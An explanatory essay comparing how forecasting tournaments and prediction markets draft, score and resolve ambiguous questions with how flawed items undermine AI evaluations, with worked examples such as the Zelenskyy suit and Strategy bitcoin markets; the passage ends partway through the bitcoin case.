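# Ill-posed questions in forecasting tournaments, and what AI evaluations can learn from how they are handled

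## Forecasting questions, AI test items and the ways both can be ill-posed

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people or teams assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. An AI evaluation is a set of problems that developers or outside testers give to an AI system to measure what it can do. Both produce a score meant to measure skill, and that score is only as reliable as the questions. A question is ill-posed if its wording does not allow a single defensible answer, or if no one can establish what that answer is. Tournament organisers have dealt with such questions for more than a decade by developing drafting standards, procedures for deciding outcomes and rules for cancelling questions. AI evaluators have the same problem on a large scale. Audits in 2026 found that about 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark were broken and that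 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark contained errors.

### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament that became the model for most later ones. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes its aim as finding out which of five competing research programmes could produce the most accurate probability judgements. Each programme recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their estimates. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, participants answered about 100 questions a year, and the teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who scored them against events. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock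 and Barbara Mellers helped to lead, won by a wide margin. IARPA (2017) later released the project's data, which include millions of forecasts.

The questions were concrete. One was "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Others concerned oil prices or clashes between China and Japan. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports 482 resolved questions over the four seasons (85, 114, 147 and 136), with a median life of 82 days.

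Intelligence officials wrote the questions at first, and political scientists on the Good Judgment team took over in the third year. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable or what Vladimir Putin intends, but Tetlock (2015) acknowledges in *Edge Master Class 2015* that neither question can go into a tournament as it stands. A usable question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could tell from the wording alone whether the event happened. Questions that pass tend to be about small things, such as Spanish bond yields, and each answer gives only a little information about the larger issue.

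### Scoring platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, an offshoot of the Good Judgment Project, are public websites that continue the tournament format. Forecasters on both sites state a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Each site combines the individual forecasts into a crowd forecast and scores each forecaster after resolution (the official decision on how the question turned out).

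A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. On Polymarket, one dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share. After resolution, the winning share pays a dollar and the losing share pays nothing. If Yes shares trade at $0.65, the implied chance of the event is about 65%. Kalshi, a US exchange, sells contracts on the same principle. The Good Judgment Project ran play-money markets alongside its polls, and Atanasov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two.

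The difference matters more for ill-posed questions. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and if they decide it has no fair answer, they can leave it unscored without anyone having to give money back. On Polymarket, a proposer usually submits an outcome and posts a bond. Others can challenge the outcome, and disputes go to an outside system called UMA. By then, traders have bought and sold at prices that reflected their own reading of the rules. Atanasov and colleagues also point out that one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses, while a Brier score on any single question is bounded. A single bad resolution can therefore damage a trader's record more than a forecaster's.

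### One question from draft to score

In December 2018 the CNN programme *Fareed Zakaria GPS* used Good Judgment Open to ask the public whether the military forces, militia or law enforcement personnel of China and another country would have a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before 1 January 2020 (Good Judgment Open, *Will there be a lethal confrontation*, 2018).

Most of the work in drafting a question goes into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how it resolves. "Lethal" meant one death among the military, militia or law enforcement personnel of either side. The death of a militiaman posing as a fisherman would have counted, but not that of an ordinary fisherman, and the background text noted that some Chinese personnel had once posed that way. The drafters also had to set an exact deadline, and the question closed at 07:59 UTC on 1 January,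 which is one minute before midnight in California. Later drafters on the site went further. For Good Judgment Open's *Will the US national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2025), about Iran, they ruled that a cyberattack alone would not count, excluded the CIA from "military forces", and named credible open-source media reporting as the standard of evidence.

The China question drew 2,252 forecasters, compared with an average of 160 for the site's older questions. They made only 2,993 forecasts in total, so most of them must have forecast just once. The final crowd forecast was 0% for Yes, and the question resolved No.

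Scoring came next. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 5% on the China question would score 0.05² = 0.0025, and one who gave 20% would score 0.04. If the question had resolved Yes, the 5% forecaster would have scored 0.95² = 0.9025. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Tournaments usually average a forecaster's daily scores over the days a question is open, and each forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. Many papers on the IARPA tournament add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles the score on a two-way question and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

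Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. The rule penalizes confident errors heavily. A 99% forecast scores −0.01 if right and −4.6 if wrong, while a 99.9% forecast scores −0.001 or −6.9. So when a question is resolved incorrectly, the forecasters who were most confident in the right answer lose the most points.

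Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. The table shows the expected scores for four possible reports by a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance. The last column uses a naive rule, under which the score is the probability given to the actual outcome.

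| Reported probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected naive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier and logarithmic scores by reporting what they believe, whereas under the naive rule they do best by claiming certainty. For the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The report affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*.

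The *q* in that formula is the probability that the organisers will *resolve* the question Yes. This equals the probability of the event only when the question is clear. When it is unclear, a proper rule rewards the forecaster for guessing how an administrator will read the text, which causes much of the trouble with ill-posed questions.

### How an AI evaluation works

An AI evaluation has simpler parts. An item is a single problem or task, the reference answer is the answer treated as correct, and the grader is whatever marks the system's response. In a mathematics benchmark, the item may be a problem whose answer is a whole number, and the grader a short program that checks whether the system's number matches the reference answer. In a coding benchmark, the item is often a real bug report with a copy of the software, and the grader is a set of tests, usually hidden from the system, that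 the repaired software must pass. For essays or advice, the grader may be a person or another AI model with a marking guide. The pass rate is the share of items the grader marks correct, so 400 out of 500 gives 80%.

Many recent items are tasks for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools. These items also need an environment, such as a simulated computer with files, installed programs and perhaps a network connection, and that environment can break too.

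A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide which safeguards a system needs and whether to release it. A low pass rate suggests that a system is safe, so an item that nobody could pass makes the system look safer than it is.

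### Four sources of trouble

**The wording allows several readings.** Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, since forecasters could take it to mean civil war, default or a slow loss of influence. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Sometimes each sentence is clear but two of them conflict. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a Kalshi market whose detailed criteria did not match its headline question, and says that many traders lost real money. In AI testing, a hypothetical coding item might give the instruction "sort the records by date" but have hidden tests that accept only newest-first order. A system that sorted oldest-first would fail despite following the instruction.

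**The facts cannot be established.** A question can be clear even though nobody can find the answer. If a crewman had died in a collision in the South China Sea, and one government had reported the death while the other denied it, the Good Judgment Open question might have been impossible to resolve. Metaculus has a separate outcome, "Ambiguous", for cases where reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. In AI testing, the problem is worst in hazardous subjects. An item may depend on whether a step in a dangerous laboratory procedure would work. If nobody has published the experiment and nobody can responsibly run it, the reference answer is one expert's opinion.

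**An assumption behind the question fails.** Metaculus posted the question "Will Facebook implement a feature to explain news feed recommendations before 2026?" The author meant the first such feature, and did not know that Facebook already had one when the question opened. The facts were clear, but neither Yes nor No fitted them, so Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. The AI counterpart is an agent task that depends on something outside the item, such as an exchange rate that the system must fetch from a particular website. If the site shuts down, the task becomes impossible even though its wording is unchanged.

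**The recorded answer or the grader is wrong.** Metaculus acknowledges that it sometimes finds a resolution was wrong given the information available at the time, and it can then resolve the question again. AI test items can also have wrong recorded answers, which can easily come from errors in published sources. For example, Mellers and colleagues illustrate the Brier score with a 60% forecast that proves right. Their formula adds both squared errors, (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)², but they give the result as 0.16. The sum is 0.32; 0.16 is the score under the single-outcome version. A test item based on that passage would have 0.16 as its reference answer, so the correct answer, 0.32, would be marked wrong. Graders can also accept wrong answers, as when an incomplete set of tests passes a repair that does not fix the bug.

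A wrong reference answer makes an item flawed but not ill-posed, because a right answer exists and someone could look it up or work it out. "Flawed" is the broader term, covering any item whose wording, reference answer, grader or environment makes its score misleading. An evaluator can correct a wrong reference answer and keep the item, but an item with no defensible answer needs to be rewritten or removed.

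### Where the comparison is loose

The answer to a forecasting question does not exist yet when the question is written, so the drafter has to provide for every way the future might go. Metaculus concedes that most questions, even very well-crafted ones, cannot do this. The author of a test item is supposed to know the answer when writing it, and can check it by solving the item again or paying a second expert to solve it without seeing the reference answer. Evaluators therefore have less excuse for a wrong answer than tournament organisers have for an unforeseen event. Checking still takes expert time, however, and it cannot prevent problems that arise later, such as the closure two years on of a website the item relies on.

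Forecasters also help by reporting flaws in questions. On Metaculus, anyone who spots a conflict in the criteria can alert the administrators in a comment. Metaculus prefers early reports, so a complaint first raised after the question has closed has to meet a higher standard of evidence. A popular question therefore has hundreds of readers with a stake in its wording. A model under evaluation normally has no such way to report a problem. It may write in its response that the instructions contradict each other, but a grader that only runs tests will still record a failure, and the remark will go unnoticed unless somebody reads the log.

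A forecaster who cannot tell which of two readings the organisers will adopt can hedge by answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. In most AI evaluations the system cannot hedge this way, because it must choose one reading and pass or fail on it.

Finally, a forecasting question can't be reused once it resolves, while evaluators give the same items to one system after another, often for years. A flaw missed in the first round keeps distorting later comparisons. Many evaluators also keep their items secret to stop the answers leaking into training data, so fewer outsiders can spot the flaws.

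## Writing a question that can be resolved

### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyance test comes from decision analysis, a method of making business and government decisions by assigning probabilities to whatever is uncertain. In the 1970s, analysts at the research institute SRI International obtained these probabilities by interviewing experts, and found that badly defined quantities caused trouble in the interviews. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) recommended checking whether a clairvoyant could give the value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. Their suggested replacement, the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980 at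 the Chicago Commodity Exchange, still doesn't specify the kind of wheat.

The test may be older than the 1978 manual, which had an earlier version in 1973. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) had also already described the group's interview methods. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, called it the clarity test and wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that it "makes sure we know what we are talking about". He later described the clairvoyant as someone who knows every event and measurement, past and future, but has no judgement. The clairvoyant could report how many ships collided in the South China Sea, but not whether China had behaved aggressively.

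Forecasters mostly know the test through Tetlock, and Metaculus names it after him in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. The guidelines give "Will the US decline as a world power?" as one example of a question that fails. Someone who could see the whole of 2050 would still have to ask what kind of decline the author meant, and by when. Metaculus suggests replacing it with narrower questions: whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether US public debt will rise above 200% of GDP. These questions still need work. The IMF publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for differences in prices, and China already leads on the adjusted measure. The questions about the dollar and the debt have no deadline.

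The question "Will North Korea launch a missile before 1 July?" is also ambiguous. If a missile explodes on the pad, the clairvoyant sees the explosion but still can't say whether it was a launch. The drafter could require the missile to leave the pad, but then one that fell into the sea after ten seconds would count. Requiring it to leave North Korean airspace would exclude both cases. The right choice depends on why somebody wants the answer. An analyst interested in North Korea's intentions might want to count a failed attempt, while one interested in the range of its missiles would not.

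### Metaculus's drafting rules

Volunteer moderators on Metaculus review each draft question before it opens. Once it opens, the site strongly discourages changes because people have already forecast on the old wording. The author therefore has to anticipate problems.

Question writers should start by defining their terms. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is ambiguous because governments now seldom declare war and may call an invasion a "special military operation". Everyday verbs can be ambiguous too. At the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced but may not have sung. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found it too ambiguous to say whether she had "performed", while Polymarket's contract initially resolved Yes.

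Metaculus also tells question writers to name an authoritative source, and a fallback in case that source stops publishing. Without a fallback, a question about unemployment could become unanswerable if the government closed its statistics office. Writers should also imagine events that almost meet the conditions and state in advance how each would count, so that administrators don't have to invent a rule when they already know which forecasters it will favour.

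Metaculus gives its moderators a separate checklist and explains the reasons behind it. Dates must be absolute, because many questions stay open for years and a reader in 2035 may not know when "the next ten years" began. The headline must not make a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria, because people who read only the headline would then forecast something else. Moderators also look out for questions that depend on another Metaculus question, because linking to it shortens the text but hides its conditions from forecasters.

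Metaculus tries to avoid questions that depend on somebody using particular words. One of its examples of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. A politician under pressure to say something may be deliberately vague, and forecasters then argue about whether the statement counts. Metaculus has found that broader definitions do not prevent these arguments, so it prefers questions about actions or facts. It makes an exception for formal terms, such as a court's verdict.

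Metaculus's policy is to reject any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. The clairvoyance test doesn't catch these questions. For example, a question about the number of potholes in Ohio would pass because a clairvoyant could count them, but Metaculus would have to send someone to do it. The policy can exclude some of the most useful questions, because they need an investigation to answer.

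### Forecasting the source or the truth

A question writer who names a source has to decide whether forecasters are predicting what the source will do or the fact it reports. In Metaculus's examples, "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about what the World Health Organization will do, while a question on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record "according to NASA" is about the temperature, and NASA's figures are just a good way to measure it. Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the fact unless the writer stresses otherwise.

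Tradesports, an early prediction market, took the opposite approach with a contract on a North Korean missile test (Gil, 2021, *Types of specification problems in forecasting*). For a Yes resolution, the missile had to leave North Korean airspace, and the US Department of Defense had to confirm it. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for national security reasons. Tradesports resolved the contract No and said that traders were obliged to know the rules before placing an order.

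A careful trader would have multiplied the chance of a qualifying launch by the chance that the department would confirm one. With chances of 80% and 50%, the chance of a Yes resolution was 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Gil thinks traders seem to have forecast the launch and ignored the need for confirmation. Anyone using the market price to judge the chance of a launch therefore got useful information, at the traders' expense. If everyone had read the rules closely, the price would have predicted the resolution better but been less useful for judging whether North Korea would launch.

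Metaculus's default avoids that outcome, but it gives administrators more discretion, because they must choose other evidence when the named source is silent.

### Kinds of specification problem

Gil, who wrote his analysis at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sorts badly specified questions into three overlapping groups. Ambiguous questions lack clear criteria. Misaligned questions have criteria that don't match what the asker wants to know, as in the Tradesports contract. Uncompelling questions are too dull or unimportant to attract forecasters, which matters most on sites that don't pay them.

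*Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, divides question-writing problems more finely, into six kinds. The table lists them with examples from the guide, and adds whether the clairvoyance test would reveal each one.

| Problem | Example | Does the clairvoyance test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A question about "AGI" with no definition | Yes |
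| Underspecification | Speech software must beat human listeners, and a study finds that it does so in some domains but not in most | Yes, if the drafter thinks of the case |
| Spurious resolution | "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" resolves Yes because the US government takes over Ford, which has a self-driving car division | No |
| Trivial pathway | The date of a superhuman *Angry Birds* program depends on whether anyone bothers to build one | No |
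| Badly set parameter | AI must be able to do 100% of jobs, so a few odd occupations decide the answer | No |
| Bad incentive | "Will the world end in 2024?", where nobody would be left to collect points for a correct Yes | No |

A resolution is spurious when an event meets the letter of the criteria but has nothing to do with the reason for asking. The guide adapts an example from the Good Judgment Project, a question on whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life. The question would have resolved Yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. The later Good Judgment Open question defined a lethal confrontation more narrowly and would have excluded this case.

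Trivial pathways are harder to notice, because the question can still resolve normally. The *Angry Birds* question was meant to find out how hard it was for software to reason about physics. Forecasters could see that few people cared about the annual competition, so it made sense to estimate whether anyone with enough money and skill would take an interest. Even accurate forecasts would have provided little information about the technology.

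Gil adds that traders may change the outcome themselves, a danger that grows with the amount of money at stake. He cites a Polymarket market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Someone went to the rapper's livestream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more, apparently to influence the count.

### A bet on cultured meat and a market on student debt

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether any restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a product made mainly of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, for under $100. According to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured on 19 December 2020, for about $17. By mid-October 2021 the club had stopped offering them because of production delays.

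Ordinary words made the bet hard to resolve. The figures were clear, since $17 is well under $100 and 70% is most of a nugget. But "regularly", as Gil explains, could refer to the months leading up to the end of 2021 or to any period before then. It was also unclear what counted as a restaurant. Another candidate, the test kitchen of the company SuperMeat, gave its food away at first, so it might not have been selling anything. The two men brought in an arbiter, who defined the terms further and settled the bet, but even the arbiter was not certain the decision was correct.

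A similar question, Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), did not have "regularly" in its headline, and Metaculus resolved it Yes on the day of the Singapore sale. That wording was simpler, but a one-night publicity event could satisfy it. The bettors could have kept the requirement of regular sales by specifying that a restaurant must sell the product to paying customers on at least 30 separate days.

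Kalshi's market on student debt had the opposite fault, because the company defined its terms at great length. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022), sent to the US derivatives regulator before the contract was listed, gives the headline as "Will student debt be forgiven?" Kalshi meant broad-based forgiveness. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, and every federal borrower had to be eligible, apart from a dozen permitted restrictions such as an income limit. Kalshi listed examples that would and would not qualify, and identified bills in Congress by number. Only executive orders and bills that became law would count.

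The Kalshi market that the LessWrong contributor cited was about student debt forgiveness. After President Biden announced a forgiveness plan on 24 August 2022, Kalshi emailed its traders to explain that forgiveness through a route such as a presidential memo or an Education Department rule would not count. If the debt was forgiven that way, the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve No. Kalshi apologised for the confusion.

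A clairvoyant could have resolved the question using Kalshi's criteria. But the headline was broader than the criteria, and most of the detail concerned who would benefit, so traders could easily overlook the limit on which government actions counted. The writer David Epstein posed a question about the same policy on Good Judgment Open, and specified an executive order or federal legislation in the question itself. The day after Biden's announcement, the site told forecasters that, as far as it could tell, nobody had yet taken official action. Kalshi's No would also have fitted the ordinary meaning of its headline, because courts blocked the plan that autumn before it had cancelled anyone's debt, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2023.

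### Rewriting a vague question about AI

Suppose the manager of a court wants to know whether to go on hiring human interpreters, and asks:

> Will AI soon be as good as a human interpreter?

The clairvoyant would need to know which languages, what sort of interpreting, which humans and how soon. A first revision supplies these.

> Before January 1, 2029, will an AI system interpret Spanish court testimony into English more accurately than certified court interpreters?

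The revision adds a deadline, a task and a group of people for comparison, but it also drops every language except Spanish. AI developers have far more training text and speech in Spanish than in most languages, so we could infer little from a Yes about how AI would perform for a witness who speaks Quechua. The revision still doesn't define "more accurately" or assign anyone to measure it, so the next draft does both.

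> Before January 1, 2029, will a peer-reviewed study report that an AI system made fewer meaning-changing errors per hour than certified interpreters, on at least 50 hours of Spanish court testimony?

An administrator could probably resolve this question in 15 minutes by reading a paper. But because the question requires a study, it would resolve No if no researcher published a suitable one in time, even if AI outperformed every interpreter in the country. Forecasters would end up estimating academic interest in court interpreting. The wording also permits a spurious Yes, because a system might make few errors by waiting until the witness had finished testifying before it translated anything, which would be useless in a courtroom. The organisers could remove both problems by running the test themselves.

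> Will AI make fewer errors than certified interpreters in our November 2028 test of Spanish court testimony?
>
> We will play the same 50 hours of recorded testimony to three AI systems on public sale, which we will name before the question opens, and to ten certified interpreters. Each system and interpreter must translate every sentence into English within five seconds of its end. Two other certified interpreters, who will not know which translations came from AI, will count the meaning-changing errors, and we will average their counts. The question resolves Yes if at least one AI system makes fewer errors than the average interpreter. A tie resolves No.

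The result no longer depends on academic journals, a slow system cannot win, and the headline matches the criteria. But the test would take weeks and be expensive, so Metaculus would accept the question only if it thought the subject important. Naming the systems in advance stops anyone from choosing a convenient competitor later, but it also excludes any better system that appears in the meantime. Interpreters working from a recording cannot ask a witness to repeat an answer, as they might in court. People could also disagree about what changes the meaning of a sentence, so the organisers would do well to publish some marked examples.

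This last draft relies on an AI evaluation in which the items are recordings and two people grade the answers. If a recording is inaudible or the graders misunderstand a regional expression, the error will distort the forecasters' scores as well as the AI systems' results.

### Does precision cost relevance?

The manager's original question was more relevant to the hiring decision than the final draft is. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. He says some critics would compare tournaments to the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He accepts that researchers have good methods for measuring forecast accuracy but much less developed ones for measuring question quality.

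Question writers can deliberately leave some ambiguity in a question. Gil argues that if the criteria seem likely to miss the point, it may be better to have a trusted arbiter resolve the question by its spirit than to rely on strict wording. Forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision, which is easy if the spirit is obvious but unpleasant if it is not.

Tetlock proposes asking many narrow questions about a large issue. To learn whether China is becoming more aggressive, a tournament could ask about a clash with Japan in the East China Sea, an attempt to block US naval forces in the western Pacific, moves against the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, drone sales and defence spending. Each question passes the clairvoyance test, and experts choose the set so that the answers together bear on the larger issue. When he described these question clusters in 2015, nobody had tried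 them systematically on a large scale.

The forecaster still has to combine the answers. Tetlock suggests asking how likely each event would be if one view of the issue were correct, and how likely if a rival view were. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that China has become more aggressive. She picks three events and gives each a 30% chance of happening if China has become more aggressive and a 10% chance if it has not. Each event that happens multiplies her odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, and each that does not happen multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78. If two of the three happen, her odds go from 1:1 to 7:1, a probability of about 88%.

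That calculation assumes the events are independent given whichever view is correct. If a single naval clash accounted for both Yes answers, the second would add no information and the probability would be only 70%. A cluster of six questions can therefore provide much less evidence than it appears to.

The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a related objection when Tetlock presented the idea. She said each event might be a brief response to local circumstances, and a series of them need not mean that a country would act more aggressively on something big. Tetlock agreed that it need not, but replied that the questions in a cluster cover somewhat different things and that the results can still shift a debate toward one side. Levi's objection is a good one against just counting the Yes answers. It is weaker if analysts estimate beforehand how likely each event is under each view, because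 an event that is equally likely under both leaves the odds between them unchanged. Those estimates are still matters of opinion, though, and the tournament does not score them, so analysts can agree on how the questions resolved and still disagree about what the answers mean.

Tetlock would like opponents in public debates to write the questions. In a dispute over economic policy, for example, each camp would write ten or twenty questions that it expected to answer better than its rival. A camp that did better on both sets would clearly win. He doubts that many famous commentators would take part, since their admirers already expect them to win. Gil also points out practical problems with using several indicators. Forecasters have limited time and may skip many of the questions, and they may care less about indicators whose connection to the main issue is hard to see.

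Drazen Prelec of MIT, who worked with the Good Judgment team, proposed a way to keep the broad question. Forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts would conclude, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. The organisers could then use the panel's verdict to resolve the question without defining "aggressive". But the forecast would be about the panel's opinion, so it would be useful only to someone who trusts the panel's judgement about Russia.

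## Deciding the outcome when wording and events disagree

Prelec's panel would have had to decide what "aggressive" meant and whether it described Russia. Every forecasting site needs someone to make such decisions, because no question writer foresees everything. At Metaculus the staff make them, and at Kalshi the exchange does. On Polymarket's international site, disputes go to anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, many of whom also bet on the site.

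### Staff decisions at Metaculus

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters accept the written terms when they take part, so administrators follow a reasonable reading of the text whenever they can. If the criteria conflict with the background section, the criteria take priority. Administrators still use common sense to fill in what the question's writer left out. For example, if a question asks whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, they would not count the 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

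A flawed question is harder to fix once people have forecast on it. Suppose half the forecasters read an ambiguous question one way and answer 90%, while the other half read it another way and answer 10%. If the administrators adopt the second reading and the question resolves No, the first group's Brier score for the period before the clarification is 0.81 and the second group's is 0.01, although both groups read the text carefully. Metaculus is therefore most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, when forecasters can still update with little effect on their scores. It may also clarify if the criteria contradict each other, or if it can add detail without substantially changing the meaning. In many other cases it leaves the question unscored.

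The higher standard of evidence for late complaints applies only if nobody mentioned the problem while the question was open. Once a question has closed, a forecaster may know which reading would improve their score. An AI developer who disputes a test item after seeing its model fail is in a similar position. The complaint may still be right, and some gaps in the wording appear only when something unexpected happens, so requiring more evidence makes more sense than rejecting all late complaints.

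Metaculus can re-resolve a question, and question writers sometimes rely on this. For example, an election question can resolve when the race is first called, so that forecasters get their scores quickly, and then resolve again if the final count differs. If a named source has shut down or become inadequate, administrators try to find an equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

For questions that might rank in the top 1% on the site for impact, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria with authority to decide the outcome. The council picks the resolution that best fits the question, and Metaculus can appoint a substitute if a member is unavailable. An "Ambiguous" result is less likely because the council can choose between two defensible answers. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' decision as well as the event, as with Prelec's panel.

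### Exchange decisions at Kalshi

Kalshi makes the final decision on how all its markets resolve. A spokesperson told Barron's that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios" (Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). The dispute over Cardi B's halftime appearance suggests that contracts can't cover every scenario. Kalshi handles disputes under rules that it has filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Traders know who is responsible for a decision, although the exchange is interpreting its own wording.

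The financial firm Galaxy (2026) notes that federal law gives exchanges registered with the CFTC duties concerning the integrity of settlement and conflicts of interest. These exchanges also file a contract's terms with the regulator, as Kalshi did for a contract on student debt, which creates a dated public record of the wording. The CFTC has since issued a rule and a proposal on event contracts, amid a court fight over sports contracts (ReadWrite, *Event Contracts*, 2026).

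### Polymarket's vote, step by step

Polymarket's procedure is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts a proposed outcome unless somebody objects.

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750 according to NexusFi. Anyone could once do this, and inexperienced proposers often acted too early, lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. A change in August 2025 limited proposals to approved addresses (The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*).
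2. Anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market settles.
3. After a first challenge, a proposer submits an outcome again. A second challenge sends the market to a vote of UMA holders.
4. Voters argue on the chat service Discord and have 48 to 96 hours to vote. Each token carries one vote. Besides Yes and No, they can answer that it is too early to tell.
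5. An answer needs 65% of the vote. If none reaches that, voters go to another round, where support tends to move from "too early" to Yes or No (PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, a community archive of past rulings).
6. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners, and the market pays out.

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months.

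The penalty in the last step rewards voting with the majority, although it is meant to keep voters honest. If voters all expect each other to choose the true answer, the true answer is also the safe one. But a voter who believes the answer is Yes and expects 95% of the others to vote No should expect to lose tokens by voting Yes. So a strong hint about how others will vote can decide the result, even if the hint is wrong.

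Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. When reporters asked Trump if he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, he said "I have". Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On 29 March, someone with roughly 10% of the vote announced on Discord that they were voting Yes, and the market price rose as high as 96.5 cents without any fresh news. Polymarket then said in a note that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No.

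### Zelenskyy's suit

Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Polymarket opened a market that would resolve Yes if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025". That June he went to a NATO meeting in a black jacket and trousers, without a tie. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but UMA voters were reluctant to agree, and the market resolved No (Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026)). Galaxy puts the market's trading volume at $237 million.

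Voters had relied on what they took to be the spirit of the market. They defined a suit as a Western-style matching jacket and trousers of the same material, typically worn with a dress shirt and often with a tie. PolymarketGuide adds that a news report of a "suit jacket" would not count, and that a foreign word such as the Ukrainian *костюм* would count only if the context clearly meant a Western suit. Traders who had bet on Yes could answer that none of this was in the rule, and that journalists had used the ordinary word for what they saw. Even the voters' definition doesn't clearly exclude the outfit, since it doesn't require a tie.

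The clairvoyant would have seen the whole outfit and still needed to ask what the drafter meant. One line about matching cloth, shirts and ties would have prevented most of the argument. Instead, voters made up a definition during the first dispute and then applied it to other versions of the market. PolymarketGuide notes that a definition fixed this way can prevail even if news outlets later agree on a different description.

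### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoins, and its chairman, Michael Saylor, was known for promising never to sell. Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether the company would. According to a copy of the June market's rules in Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?*, the market would resolve Yes if the company sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title. The primary source was "information from MSTR and on-chain data", meaning the company itself and the public record of bitcoin transactions, but credible news reports would also count.

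On 1 June 2026 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million (Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026)). The filing gives its figures as of 4 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May, so the sale happened at least eight hours before the May market's deadline.

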